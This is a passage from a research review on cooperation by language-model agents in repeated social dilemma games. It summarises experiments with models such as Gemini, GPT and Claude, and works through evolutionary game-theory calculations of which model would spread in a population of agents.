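The models also responded differently to changes in the game. As Pal and colleagues raised the chance that the game would end after each round, Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated less, which makes sense because there is less future cooperation to lose. Claude Sonnet 4 played Forgiver even when that chance was 50%. When the researchers raised the cost of cooperating until it nearly equalled the benefit, GPT-5 came close to always defecting. A ranking of models from long games with a low cost of cooperating may therefore not hold for short games or games with a high cost. The Anh Han and co-authors (2026) examine how the size of the stakes and the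 language of the prompt also influence strategies in the repeated game.

In strategy tests, researchers simulate mistakes by reversing some moves at random, which they call noise. Willis and colleagues reversed 10% of moves in their 2025 study. Under the default prompt, the average payoff when cooperative strategies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet met each other fell from 2.99 points a round to 2.07. Two players who always tried to cooperate and ignored every error would still average 2.89, so most of the loss must come from how the strategies reacted, for example by retaliating against an accidental defection and setting off further retaliation. With the prose prompt, the payoff fell only from 2.64 to 2.51, so the wording of the prompt affected how much errors lowered the payoff.

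### Does stronger reasoning make models less cooperative?

Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared four of them with similar models that answer directly. The table shows how often each cooperated in 100 trials of a single-round game, without reasoning and then with it.

| Models compared | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
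| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95, then 16 | 96, then 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96, then 3 | 100, then 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 3, then 0 | 23, then 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100, then 96 | 99, then 93 |

The drop in cooperation is very large for OpenAI and Google and small for Anthropic, while DeepSeek-V3 cooperated little to begin with. But defecting is the right choice in a single round for a player who wants points, so these models may have assumed that their goal was to earn points for themselves and chosen correctly. This doesn't show what they would do if a partner could respond.

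Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason in steps, and its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% with no intermediate steps to 33% with fifteen. GPT-4o had generated the steps itself, and in one example they included ensuring self-interest, so the procedure may have added a selfish goal as well as more reasoning.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested each model by having seven copies of it play 15 rounds of a public goods game, with 20 tokens each per round. Before contributing, each agent chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without this option. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average and GPT-4o 13.7, compared with 5.4 for the reasoning model o1-mini. Some o1-mini agents explained that contributing nothing would maximize their own payoff.

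These results support the claim that reasoning lowers cooperation, but those for another model, o3-mini, point the other way. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the low reasoning setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although the researchers could afford only one run at the high setting. Earnings nevertheless fell, as punishments became more common relative to rewards.

Reasoning has little effect on how often newer models cooperate in repeated games. In Affonso's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at almost the same rate with and without thinking (39.3% and 39.8%), and the two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash differed by only two percentage points. Pal and colleagues ran matches with a known length of ten rounds, and GPT-5, a reasoning model, cooperated in every round but the last. Reasoning clearly reduced cooperation in single-round games for some model families of 2024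 and early 2025, but a model that reasons more doesn't necessarily cooperate less over many rounds.

### Selection among agents built on one model

Several studies not only measure how cooperative a model is but also simulate selection, though all agents in a population run on the same model. The earliest, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, all long since superseded. Twelve agents played a donor game, in which one agent could give up some of its resources and another received twice that amount. No two agents met twice, but donors saw how the recipient had treated its previous partner, how that partner had treated its own previous partner, and so on, up to three rounds back. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents received the survivors' strategies as advice to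 modify. The simulation ran for ten generations.

Cooperation rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell with GPT-4o and did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the best run for each model, the fraction of resources that agents gave away rose by an average of 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o.

Even with Claude, cooperation failed to develop in two of five runs. In those two, the first generation gave away 44% and 47% of its resources, compared with 50% to 54% in the other three. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population needs a minimum of initial generosity, although five runs are too few to establish a threshold. They also found that Claude's new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had received, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. Some of the trend may therefore reflect how each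 model rewrites advice, a bias that Pilgrim and colleagues tried to measure with their neutral runs.

In January 2025, Willis and colleagues simulated selection among the written strategies in populations of 12 agents, which evolved until only one attitude remained. Zúñiga Bolívar later used the same design. Each agent drew a new strategy of its type for every match. The populations evolved by a Moran process, in which agents that earn more are more likely to be copied, and each copy replaces a randomly chosen agent. The two 2026 follow-ups used newer models and 500 runs per condition instead of 100.

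The table gives the percentage of runs that ended with only aggressive agents under the default prompt. If attitude made no difference to copying, the figure would be 33% when each attitude starts out equally common and 67% when 8 of the 12 agents start out aggressive. The first two models are from the 2025 study, the next four from the May 2026 study and the last four from the August one.

| Model | Equal start | Equal start, noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, noise |
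| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-4o | 14 | 16 | 66 | 59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 15 | 36 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 20 | 24 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 31 | 36 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 14 | 22 | 52 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | 42 | 37 | 75 |
| Qwen3-Max | 1 | 44 | 19 | 77 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 28 | 17 | 59 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8 | 35 | 45 | 72 |

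Without noise, aggression does badly because, as with GPT-5.4 Mini's strategies, the other types score so well with each other. This is clearest for Qwen3-Max, whose aggressive strategies earned about 1 point a round against every type, while its cooperative and neutral strategies earned 3 with each other. When the types start in equal numbers, an aggressive agent earns a total of 11 points a round from its 11 matches, and a cooperative agent earns 25. Even when eight agents are aggressive, a cooperative agent earns 17.

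Noise removes much of this advantage. With an equal start, Qwen3-Max had the fewest aggressive takeovers in the table without noise and the most with it, probably because its cooperative strategies reacted badly to accidental defections. Zúñiga Bolívar groups Qwen with Kimi as resistant to aggressive takeover, but under the default prompt this is true of Qwen only when there is no noise.

In the May 2026 study, Zúñiga Bolívar reports that, with an equal start and no noise, cooperation was the most frequent outcome in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt. The neutral attitude was most frequent in the other two, in one case by less than a percentage point. Prompt style also affected the results, with Gemini 2.5 Flash ending up all-aggressive in 2% of runs with the default prompt and 24% with the prose prompt.

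Zúñiga Bolívar also concludes that models differed more between providers than between generations. Much of the data supports this. When the population started with an aggressive majority and there was no noise, the new models differed by more than 30 percentage points under both the prose and the refine prompt, while no model differed from its predecessor by more than 21. But under the default prompt, the drop from 66% for ChatGPT-4o to 22% for GPT-5.4 Mini was larger than any gap among the four new models. The two Google models also differed significantly from each other, which suggests that the provider alone doesn't explain the differences.

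Affonso's move-by-move results are another reason to retest after an upgrade. Cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Over roughly the same period, cooperation in Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%.

The August 2026 study compared models from four Chinese laboratories: DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi) and Zhipu (GLM). Cooperation was the most frequent outcome in only six of twelve combinations, but the count rose to nine when Zúñiga Bolívar had a different model recode about a tenth of the strategies. Many of the results were near-ties between the cooperative and neutral attitudes, so small changes could change which attitude came first. The original count is therefore weak evidence that these models are less cooperative than the Western ones.

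The share of aggressive takeovers was more stable, changing by at most four percentage points in the default-prompt runs. Four of the six differences between laboratories on this measure were statistically significant, but Chinese and Western models both averaged 5%, so a model's country of origin is a poor guide to its disposition.

### Why a cooperative model may still lose

All these simulations selected among prompts or attitudes within one model. The aggressive Qwen strategies met cooperative Qwen strategies but never those of Claude or Kimi. Vallinder and Hughes likewise studied only populations built on a single model, and Zúñiga Bolívar left mixed populations to future work in both papers. A model family that cooperates very well with itself could still lose population share to another family.

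Suppose copies of model A earn 3 points a round with each other and copies of model B earn 2, so A looks better in self-play. Now put one B agent among many A agents. If B earns 3.5 against A, it does better than the A agents around it, and other users have a reason to switch to B. If B earns only 2.4, it does worse than the A agents and will tend to disappear. The self-play scores are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to predict which will happen.

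Another weakness of self-play is that a model's behaviour may depend on what it believes about its partner. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel) tested seven frontier models and found that they apparently favoured copies of themselves because they expected a copy to act as they did. They cooperated just as much with a stranger that seemed likely to act the same way. If a prompt reveals that all the players are copies, a model may therefore cooperate more than it would in a market full of strangers.

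Most of the models in these studies are also small, cheap or old, and none is among the strongest of late 2026. Cost is one reason. For the August study, Zúñiga Bolívar replaced Kimi K2.6 with K2.5 because each strategy cost $0.14 and took nearly five minutes with K2.6, compared with $0.004 and 80 seconds with K2.5. Results from cheap models are relevant where companies deploy such models in large numbers, but they are weak evidence about the most capable agents.

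A measurement that is meant to predict which model will spread should record at least:

- the exact model version, its reasoning setting and how much randomness its answers contain;
- the full prompt, including the goal, the language and anything it says about the other agents;
- the payoffs, group size, number of rounds, rate of errors and whether the agents know when the game ends;
- the opponents, and how the model acts after they cooperate, after they defect and in the last round;
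- what both sides earn in every pairing of models, including each model with itself;
- the number of independent runs and how much they vary, and for written strategies, which model turned them into code.

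## Calculating which model spreads

A payoff table lists what each model earns on average against every model in the population, including itself. From this table and a rule for how owners copy one another, we can calculate which model spreads and what starting share it needs.

Two hypothetical models play the iterated prisoner's dilemma in matches of m rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Model R reciprocates by playing tit for tat, and model D always defects. Two R agents cooperate throughout and earn 3m points each. When R meets D, D gets 5 points in the first round and R gets none, and then both defect for the remaining m − 1 rounds. The table gives the payoffs per match, with values for ten rounds in parentheses.

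| | Against R | Against D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R earns | 3m (30) | m − 1 (9) |
| D earns | m + 4 (14) | m (10) |

### Average fitness and growth

Suppose the population is large and agents meet at random. If R's share is x, each agent meets an R with probability x and a D with probability 1 − x. Over ten rounds, R's average fitness is therefore 30x + 9(1 − x), and D's is 14x + 10(1 − x). When the shares are equal, R averages 19.5 points a match and D averages 12.

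The replicator equation turns this difference into a rate of growth. Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, write it for two types as:

rate of change of x = x(1 − x) × (fitness of R − fitness of D)

R spreads whenever it earns more than D, or equivalently, more than the population average. The factor x(1 − x) slows the change when either model is rare, because then there are few agents to copy or few left to convert.

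We can also calculate the spread in steps, multiplying each model's share by its fitness and dividing by the population's average fitness. If R starts at 10%, it earns 11.1 points against an average of 10.47, so its share rises to 10.6%. Its growth speeds up as R agents meet each other more often, and by the thirteenth step R makes up more than half the population. If R starts at 5%, it earns 10.05 points and D earns 10.20, so R shrinks and eventually disappears.

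Tewolde and colleagues ran 1,000 such steps on payoff tables for six real models, starting from equal shares. In one public goods game, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff at the start and the second-lowest at the end. The payoff table stayed the same, so its rank fell only because the mix of opponents changed.

### Invasion and the threshold share

A very rare newcomer almost always meets the resident model, so we can tell whether it can invade by comparing its score against the resident with the resident's score against itself. D can't invade a population of R, because it would score 14 points while the residents score 30. R can't invade a population of D either, because it would score 9 points while the residents score 10.

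When each model resists invasion by the other, the two earn the same at some threshold share. Setting 30x + 9(1 − x) equal to 14x + 10(1 − x), where x is R's share, gives 17x = 1, so R grows once its share exceeds 1/17, or about 6%. For a match of m rounds, the threshold is 1/(2m − 3).

| Rounds per match | Share above which R grows |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | None |
| 3 | 33% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 5 | 14% |
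| 10 | 6% |
| 100 | 0.5% |

With two rounds, D earns 6 points against R, the same as R earns against itself, so R never gets ahead. Longer matches help R because it always earns one point less against D than D earns against itself, while its gain from meeting another R grows with every round. *Transforming the Dilemma* (Taylor and Nowak, 2007) derives an equivalent condition for matches that end at random. With these payoffs, reciprocators can resist defectors if the chance of another round is above one half, which means more than two rounds on average.

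The same comparisons cover any pair of models A and B:

| B can invade A | A can invade B | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | The model that starts above its threshold takes over |
| Yes | Yes | The models coexist |
| Yes | No | B takes over |
| No | Yes | A takes over |

In the earlier example, copies of model A earn 3 points a round against each other, and copies of model B earn 2. If B earns 3.5 against A, it can invade a population of A. If A then earns 2.5 against B, it does better than B when nearly every agent runs B, so the population settles at half A and half B. If A earns only 1 against B, B takes over completely, and selection leaves every agent earning 2 points a round instead of 3.

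Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, used payoffs from games between language-model agents and found that a population can have more than one stable end state. The agents all ran on Kimi K2, with instructions to be cooperative, deceptive or purely payoff-maximizing, and they wrote programs that could read their opponent's code. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here, a population of either the cooperative or the deceptive type could resist invasion. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the payoff-maximizing type took over from every starting mix. A type that is safe from invasion in one task may therefore lose in another.

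### Unconditional cooperation

If model C, which always cooperates, replaces R, two C agents earn 30 points each over ten rounds, the same as two R agents, so self-play scores don't distinguish C from R. But D earns 50 points against C, which earns nothing. D's lead over C is on average 10(1 + x) points a match, where x is C's share of the population, so D outscores C at every share. Longer matches don't change the outcome because they multiply all four payoffs equally.

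When all three models are present, the defector can spread even though reciprocators are common, because it scores well against the unconditional cooperators. Suppose 45% of agents run on R, 45% on C and 10% on D. R earns 27.9 points a match, C earns 27.0 and D earns 29.8. If the C agents had run on R instead, D would have earned only 13.6.

In this case, D peaks at about 14% and then declines, because the C agents, its best source of income, lose share as D spreads. If R starts at 2% and C at 88%, however, D takes over, because R is still too rare to compete once the C agents are gone.

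R and C earn the same when no D agents are present, so C can become more common by chance without changing anyone's payoff. Once C exceeds four ninths (44%) of the population, a single new D agent will out-earn both. An operator therefore can't infer from full cooperation that the population would resist a less cooperative model.

### Small populations and chance

The replicator equation leaves out chance, which is reasonable for a large market but not for a dozen agents. Suppose each of 12 agents plays one ten-round match against every other agent.

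| Agents running on R | Total for each R agent | Total for each D agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99 | 114 |
| 2 | 120 | 118 |
| 3 | 141 | 122 |

A lone R loses because it has no other R to cooperate with. Two R agents out-earn the ten D agents, because the 30 points from their match with each other make up for their losses against the D agents. The first R therefore only has to survive by luck until a second one appears.

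We can calculate how likely that is with the Moran process, the copying rule that Willis and colleagues used in their 2025 simulations. An agent's chance of being copied at each step is proportional to its fitness. If fitness equals payoff, a lone R is about 15% more likely to disappear than to become two. Once there are two or more R agents, their number is more likely to rise than fall.

The fixation probability is the chance that a newcomer's model eventually replaces all the others. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, calculate it for a population of N agents as follows:

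1. For each possible number of R agents, from 1 to N − 1, divide D's fitness by R's.
2. Multiply the first k of these ratios together, for every k from 1 to N − 1.
3. Add up the products, add 1, and divide 1 by the result.

In our population of 12, a lone R among 11 D agents takes over 15.7% of the time. If the models made no difference to copying, each agent would have the same chance, so the neutral benchmark is 1/12, or 8.3%. A lone D among 11 R agents takes over only 0.3% of the time. Selection can therefore favour R replacing D even though R is at a disadvantage when it first arrives.

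With three rounds instead of ten, the lone R's probability falls to 3.1%, well below the benchmark. In large populations where payoffs have only a small influence on copying, selection favours R replacing D if R's threshold share is below one third. This is known as the one-third rule, and R meets it if matches last more than three rounds. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) reports that the rule holds for many models of copying.

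R needs longer matches in smaller populations. By the formula of Nowak and colleagues, it needs more than 3.75 rounds with 12 agents, 6.75 with four and 10.5 with three. Very large populations are also unfavourable to a lone R when payoffs matter more, because it would need a long run of luck to reach its threshold share. A lone R therefore does best in populations of intermediate size.

### How strongly people respond to payoffs

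Selection strength is how much payoffs influence copying. In one version of the Moran process, it is represented by w, which ranges from 0 to 1, and fitness is 1 − w + w × payoff. At w = 0, copying is random. At w = 0.001, using average payoffs per match, the lone R among 12 agents has about an 8.5% chance of taking over, barely above the neutral benchmark.

The Moran process suits an operator who fills a vacant place with a copy of a successful agent. For users who compare notes with colleagues, a better model is payoff-based imitation, usually with the Fermi rule, which *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (2006) adapted from statistical mechanics. The rule picks two agents at random. The first agent's owner then switches to the second agent's model with this probability:

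chance of switching = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × payoff gap))

The payoff gap is the second agent's payoff minus the first's, and β is the selection strength. Equal payoffs give a 50% chance of switching, and a larger gap in the second agent's favour brings the chance closer to 100%. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) notes that the rule compares two payoffs directly and lets an agent keep its current strategy. Owners can switch to a model that earns less, though this becomes rare as β rises.

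The next table applies the Fermi rule to our 12 agents, using average payoffs per match.

| β | Chance of copying an agent that earns 1 point more | Chance that a lone R replaces 11 D agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 8.3% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 17.5% |
| 1 | 73% | 11.4% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | About 1 in a million |

Weak selection helps R because it hardly affects a lone R but gives a growing group of R agents a steady advantage. A lone R starts out 1.4 points per match behind, so very strong selection removes it almost at once. Cooperation can therefore be more likely to start if users respond slowly to differences in earnings.

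Multiplying all payoffs by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten, so β = 1 represents a different strength of selection when payoffs are measured in points per match than in points per round. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) derives the same approximate fixation probabilities for both copying rules when selection is weak. With stronger selection, an analyst should try more than one rule. Negative payoffs are easier to handle with the Fermi rule because fitness in the Moran process has to stay positive, as *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) notes.

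Whether a large population follows the replicator equation depends on selection strength as well as size. Almi, Durastanti and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits for Moran Processes on Metric Strategy Spaces*, studied populations that grow while selection weakens. The replicator equation is accurate if population size multiplied by selection strength keeps growing. If this product settles at a fixed value, chance remains important, and if it shrinks towards zero, chance alone determines the outcome. A thousand users who hardly notice what their agents earn may therefore behave less predictably than a hundred who watch closely.

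### Long-run weights

Owners of agents occasionally try out other models. If these trials are rare, each new model either takes over the population or disappears before the next one arrives. The population then consists of a single model almost all the time, and a model's long-run weight is the fraction of time that the population consists of that model.

*Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) shows how to calculate the weight from the fixation probabilities when there are two models. R's weight is the chance that R replaces D, divided by the sum of that chance and the chance that D replaces R. In the Moran example with 12 agents, this is 15.7 / (15.7 + 0.3), or about 98%.

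Adding C to the possible newcomers changes the results. The table gives the chance that a single newcomer takes over from 11 residents.

| Newcomer | Residents run on R | Residents run on C | Residents run on D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R | – | 8.3% | 15.7% |
| C | 8.3% | – | 0% |
| D | 0.3% | 47% | – |

D hardly ever replaces R directly, but it can replace C after C has replaced R. If each newcomer is equally likely to run on either of the two absent models, the long-run weights are 62% for R, 29% for D and 9% for C. Making C, the unconditionally cooperative model, available raises D's weight from 2% to 29%.

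Mistakes make this route easier, because an accidental defection can set off repeated retaliation between tit-for-tat agents but not between unconditional cooperators. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* describes the sequence in a population of 100. A single tit-for-tat agent had a 1.3% chance of replacing the defectors, slightly better than the 1% expected under neutral drift. Unconditional cooperators could then easily invade tit for tat, and defectors quickly undermined the unconditional cooperators.

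Long-run weights don't show how long a takeover takes or how long it lasts. With the Fermi rule and β = 10, R's weight against D is practically 100%, but if the population starts with D, owners would have to try R about a million times before it spread through the population. For a company with a two-year contract, the starting mix matters much more than the long-run weight.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to five real models in a six-player game. A group game needs a bigger payoff table because a model's payoff depends on how many of the six seats each model occupies. For every pair of models, the researchers measured the payoffs with the first model in one to five seats and the second in the rest. They also included self-play results, where one model fills all six seats. They then weighted each payoff by the chance that a random draw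 of agents would produce that group.

### Why very small populations reward harm

If there are only two agents, one running on R and the other on D, R earns m − 1 points and D earns m + 4, so D finishes five points ahead however long the match lasts. R does well by cooperating with other R agents, and here there are none. Any copying rule that favours the higher earner will therefore favour D.

In a tiny population, harming a rival can noticeably improve an agent's relative standing, because its owner compares it with the same agents it interacts with. Reducing one rival's score by a point lowers the rivals' average by 1/(N − 1) points, where N is the population size. In a population of two, this helps the agent as much as earning one more point itself. With 12 agents it is worth 1/11 of a point, and with 1,000 agents almost nothing.

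Taylor and colleagues give an example in which this reverses the outcome. Model A earns 3.1 against itself and 1.02 against B, while B earns 3 against A and 1 against itself. A earns more against either opponent, so it wins in a very large population. But a B agent among A agents earns only 0.1 points less than an A agent would in its place, and it lowers its partner's payoff by 2.08. Biologists call this kind of behaviour spite. Spread over the other agents, the harm exceeds B's own loss if the population has 21 members or fewer, so selection favours B in these populations. A has a clear advantage in every respect only in populations of 102 or more.

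The relevant population is the group of agents within which copying takes place, which may be far smaller than the number of agents in the market. A firm that runs 200 agents but compares each one only with its latest partner, as in the earlier negotiation example, is selecting in populations of two, which always favours D. If it compared average earnings across all 200 agents, R would grow from any share above about 7%. In the six-player game of Huynh and colleagues, the favoured model also changed at moderate and high risk once the population was larger than a single group.

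### Groups and non-random matching

So far, we have assumed that agents meet at random. Cooperators do better if they mostly meet each other, and can then spread even in a single-round game where defectors earn more than they do within every group.

Suppose there are two groups of ten agents, and each agent plays one round with every other member of its group. One group has nine agents that cooperate and one that defects. The other has one that cooperates and nine that defect.

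| | Each cooperator earns | Each defector earns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly cooperative group | 24 | 45 |
| Mostly defecting group | 0 | 13 |
| Average over both groups | 21.6 | 16.2 |

The defectors earn more within each group, but the cooperators earn more on average across the population because nine of the ten cooperators are in the mostly cooperative group. Cooperation grows if owners copy successful agents from anywhere in the population, but defection grows in both groups if they copy only within their own group. The cooperators' advantage fades over time if nothing keeps them together, because defectors become more common in the mostly cooperative group.

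Suppose an agent meets its own type with probability q and a random member of the population otherwise. In the single-round game, defectors take over if q is below one third, cooperators and defectors coexist if q is between one third and one half, and cooperators take over if q is above one half. In ten-round matches, reciprocators can invade defectors from any starting share if q is above 1/21, or about 5%.

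Selection between groups can have the same effect as such matching. In the model of Taylor and Nowak, agents interact only within their group, and groups whose members earn more grow faster. A full group occasionally splits in two, and a randomly chosen group then disappears. If the population is large, selection is weak and splits are rare, cooperators with our payoffs take over when there are more groups than members per group. With groups of 20, for example, cooperators need more than 20 groups to take over, and defectors win if there are fewer than ten.

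Company departments that use different models could work in a similar way if the company expands or copies whole departments according to their total results. When a firm concentrates on one model, as Demirer and colleagues found most do, matching among its own agents is also non-random, but this helps a cooperative model only with tasks inside the firm. On a public marketplace or a shared service, agents may still meet almost at random.

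Taylor and Nowak identify assortment as the feature shared by the ways cooperation can evolve. Assortment means that cooperators are more likely to cooperate with each other than with defectors. Tit for tat achieves this without choosing its partners, because it stops cooperating with a defector after one round but keeps cooperating with another cooperator.

### Limits of the method

Small errors in the payoffs can change the prediction a lot. In the ten-round example, R earns 9 points against D, and D earns 10 against itself. If a noisy experiment measured R's payoff against D as 8, the threshold would rise from 6% to 11%, and if it measured 10, the threshold would disappear and R could grow from any share. Tewolde and colleagues repeated each combination of models only three times, and they rely on aggregated results because those for individual combinations may not be statistically significant.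 An analyst can resample the recorded matches, recalculate the table each time, and report how often the predicted winner changes.

Owners may also choose models for reasons other than their payoffs in the game. If D were cheaper than R by the equivalent of two points a match, R would need a share of about 18% to grow, three times the share it needed before. The fitness calculation should include price, speed and quality if they influence which model owners choose.

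The calculation assumes that each model's disposition stays fixed while its share of the population changes. A model update, a new prompt or an agent's memory of past partners can invalidate the payoff table. A reputation system can too, because an agent's payoff then depends both on which models are paired and on how its partner has treated others. Tewolde and colleagues left reputation games out of their replicator calculations for this reason.

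Predictions also depend on which models are in the table and on assumptions about which newcomers can appear. Huynh and colleagues found that their predicted winners were stable when they resampled the games or strengthened selection, but not when they weakened selection or removed one of the candidate models. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, re-examined two standard results that treat every newcomer as equally likely and found that other reasonable assumptions led to less cooperation in both. A table of today's models can't rule out invasion by a model released next month, so the operator needs to measure the new model against the existing ones and repeat the calculation.

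## Results when models compete in two-player games

Researchers have rarely put models from different developers into one population and let their shares change. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, did this in seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In one tournament, where most matches lasted a single round, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash grew from 8% of the agents to 67%, while OpenAI's more cooperative GPT-4o mini died out. When matches were longer, the two models finished close together.

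### How the tournaments worked

Six of the tournaments began with 24 agents: two copies each of ten classic strategies, one Gemini model and one OpenAI model. Besides tit for tat, the classic strategies included:

- grim trigger, which never cooperates again once its partner has defected;
- win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a high payoff and changes it after a low one;
- suspicious tit for tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move;
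- a Bayesian program, which guesses the partner's strategy and plays the best response to it.

Of the seven tournaments, two used Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and four used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. The last included models from three developers and had 20 agents: four copies each of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the Bayesian program and a player that moved at random.

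Each tournament had five phases, and in each phase every agent played every other agent once. After each round, the match had a fixed 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending, depending on the tournament, and no match went beyond 30 rounds. Matches therefore averaged about 9.6, 4 or 1.3 rounds. The prompt gave the models the payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0), the chance of the match ending and the moves so far. It told them to maximize their total score and to explain each move before making it.

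After each phase, the researchers divided each type's average score per move by the average for all types and squared the result. They multiplied this by the type's current number of copies and rounded to a whole number to get its new number of copies. A type that scored 20% above average would get 44% more copies before rounding. If the new population was too large, they removed agents from the lowest-scoring type that still had any, and if it was too small, they added copies of the highest-scoring type.

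### Which models gained copies

The table gives the number of copies in the fifth phase of the first six tournaments. Two copies are 8% of a population of 24, three are 13% and sixteen are 67%.

| Models | Chance of ending after each round | Gemini | OpenAI | Most common type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older | 10% | 2 | 2 | Win-stay, lose-shift (6) |
| Older | 25% | 2 | 2 | Tit for tat (3) |
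| Newer | 10% | 2 | 3 | Bayesian (7) |
| Newer | 25% | 2 | 2 | None; every type kept 2 |
| Newer | 75% | 16 | 0 | Gemini (16) |
| Newer, with a random player added every phase | 10% | 3 | 2 | Bayesian and a forgiving tit for tat (4 each) |

In the final contest, where matches had a 10% chance of ending after each round, Gemini and the Bayesian program each finished with 30% of the population. Claude had 25%, OpenAI's model had 15% and the random player had died out.

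Gemini was less cooperative than OpenAI's model in all seven tournaments, but it finished with more copies in only three. The two models tied in three others, and OpenAI's model finished with more copies in one. Gemini took over only when matches were very short.

That takeover also lowered the winners' own scores. The other third of the final population played suspicious tit for tat, which never cooperates with a partner that keeps defecting. Once nearly every agent defected, each earned about 1 point a round, compared with 3 each when two agents cooperate. Gemini averaged 2.21 points a move over the tournament and OpenAI's model 2.17, a similarity that intrigued Payne and Alloui-Cros. But OpenAI's average covers only the early phases, when many opponents still cooperated, while Gemini's also includes the later ones.

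### Did Gemini win by defecting or by adapting?

Payne and Alloui-Cros calculated how often each model cooperated after each possible outcome of the previous round. The table gives the percentages for the newer models, leaving out the tournament with the added random player. "Exploited" means the model cooperated and its partner defected.

| Model and chance of ending | Overall | After both cooperated | After it was exploited | After it exploited its partner |
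| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini, 10% | 85 | 99 | 3 | 20 |
| Gemini, 25% | 77 | 98 | 2 | 13 |
| Gemini, 75% | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI, 10% | 88 | 99 | 16 | 33 |
| OpenAI, 25% | 87 | 99.5 | 19 | 56 |
| OpenAI, 75% | 96 | 100 | 17 | – |
| Gemini, final contest | 93 | 99 | 9 | 16 |
| OpenAI, final contest | 96 | 99.6 | 47 | 32 |
| Claude, final contest | 96 | 99 | 63 | 65 |

In longer matches, both Gemini and OpenAI's model kept cooperating with a partner that cooperated. They differed more after a defection. Gemini almost always retaliated, and after a successful defection it usually defected again. OpenAI's model was more forgiving and more willing to return to cooperation.

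When the chance of a match ending after each round rose to 75%, Gemini switched to almost constant defection, while OpenAI's model kept opening with cooperation. When OpenAI's model was exploited and the match continued, it retaliated in about five cases out of six, which suggests it was not the unconditional cooperator that Payne and Alloui-Cros describe. Most matches ended before it could retaliate. Tit for tat had the same problem and died out in the same phase.

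This agrees with the payoff calculations, which show that reciprocators can hold out against constant defectors only if matches average more than two rounds. In matches averaging 1.3 rounds, a defector earns about 5.3 points against a reciprocator, while two reciprocators earn 4 each. Matches this short have too few later rounds for retaliation to make up the difference.

A model could therefore succeed in the short matches by defecting, without having to adapt. Suspicious tit for tat plays the same way whatever the match length, yet it grew from two copies to eight when matches were short. In the three 24-agent tournaments with long matches, it fell to one copy or none. Gemini's number of copies never fell in any tournament, because it cooperated when matches were long and stopped cooperating when they were short.

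Cooperating less did not help by itself. In the two tournaments with the older models, Gemini 1.5 Flash cooperated 63% and 47% of the time, compared with about 80% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both models kept two copies, and Gemini scored slightly less per move than GPT-3.5 Turbo in each tournament. The newer Gemini cooperated more than its predecessor in long matches and scored more.

Adapting thus explains Gemini's record across all the tournaments better than defecting does, although defecting better explains its one takeover. An operator whose agents meet only briefly has to worry about models that always defect and models that defect only in short matches, since both would spread equally well.

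The models' written explanations also suggest that Gemini was responding to match length. In a sample from the short-match tournament, Gemini mentioned how long the match might last in nearly all of its explanations. In one of the rare cases where it cooperated, it had wrongly calculated that the match would last four rounds on average. Payne and Alloui-Cros take such errors as evidence that the reasoning guides the move rather than justifying it afterwards. A single miscalculation is weak evidence for that, but the change in Gemini's play is clear without it.

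### Claude and the rounding rule

Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving model in the final contest, cooperating 63% of the time after being exploited, yet it finished with five copies to three for OpenAI's model. Payne and Alloui-Cros say that Claude outperformed OpenAI's model head to head, but they base this on the final number of copies and give no scores for the matches between the two.

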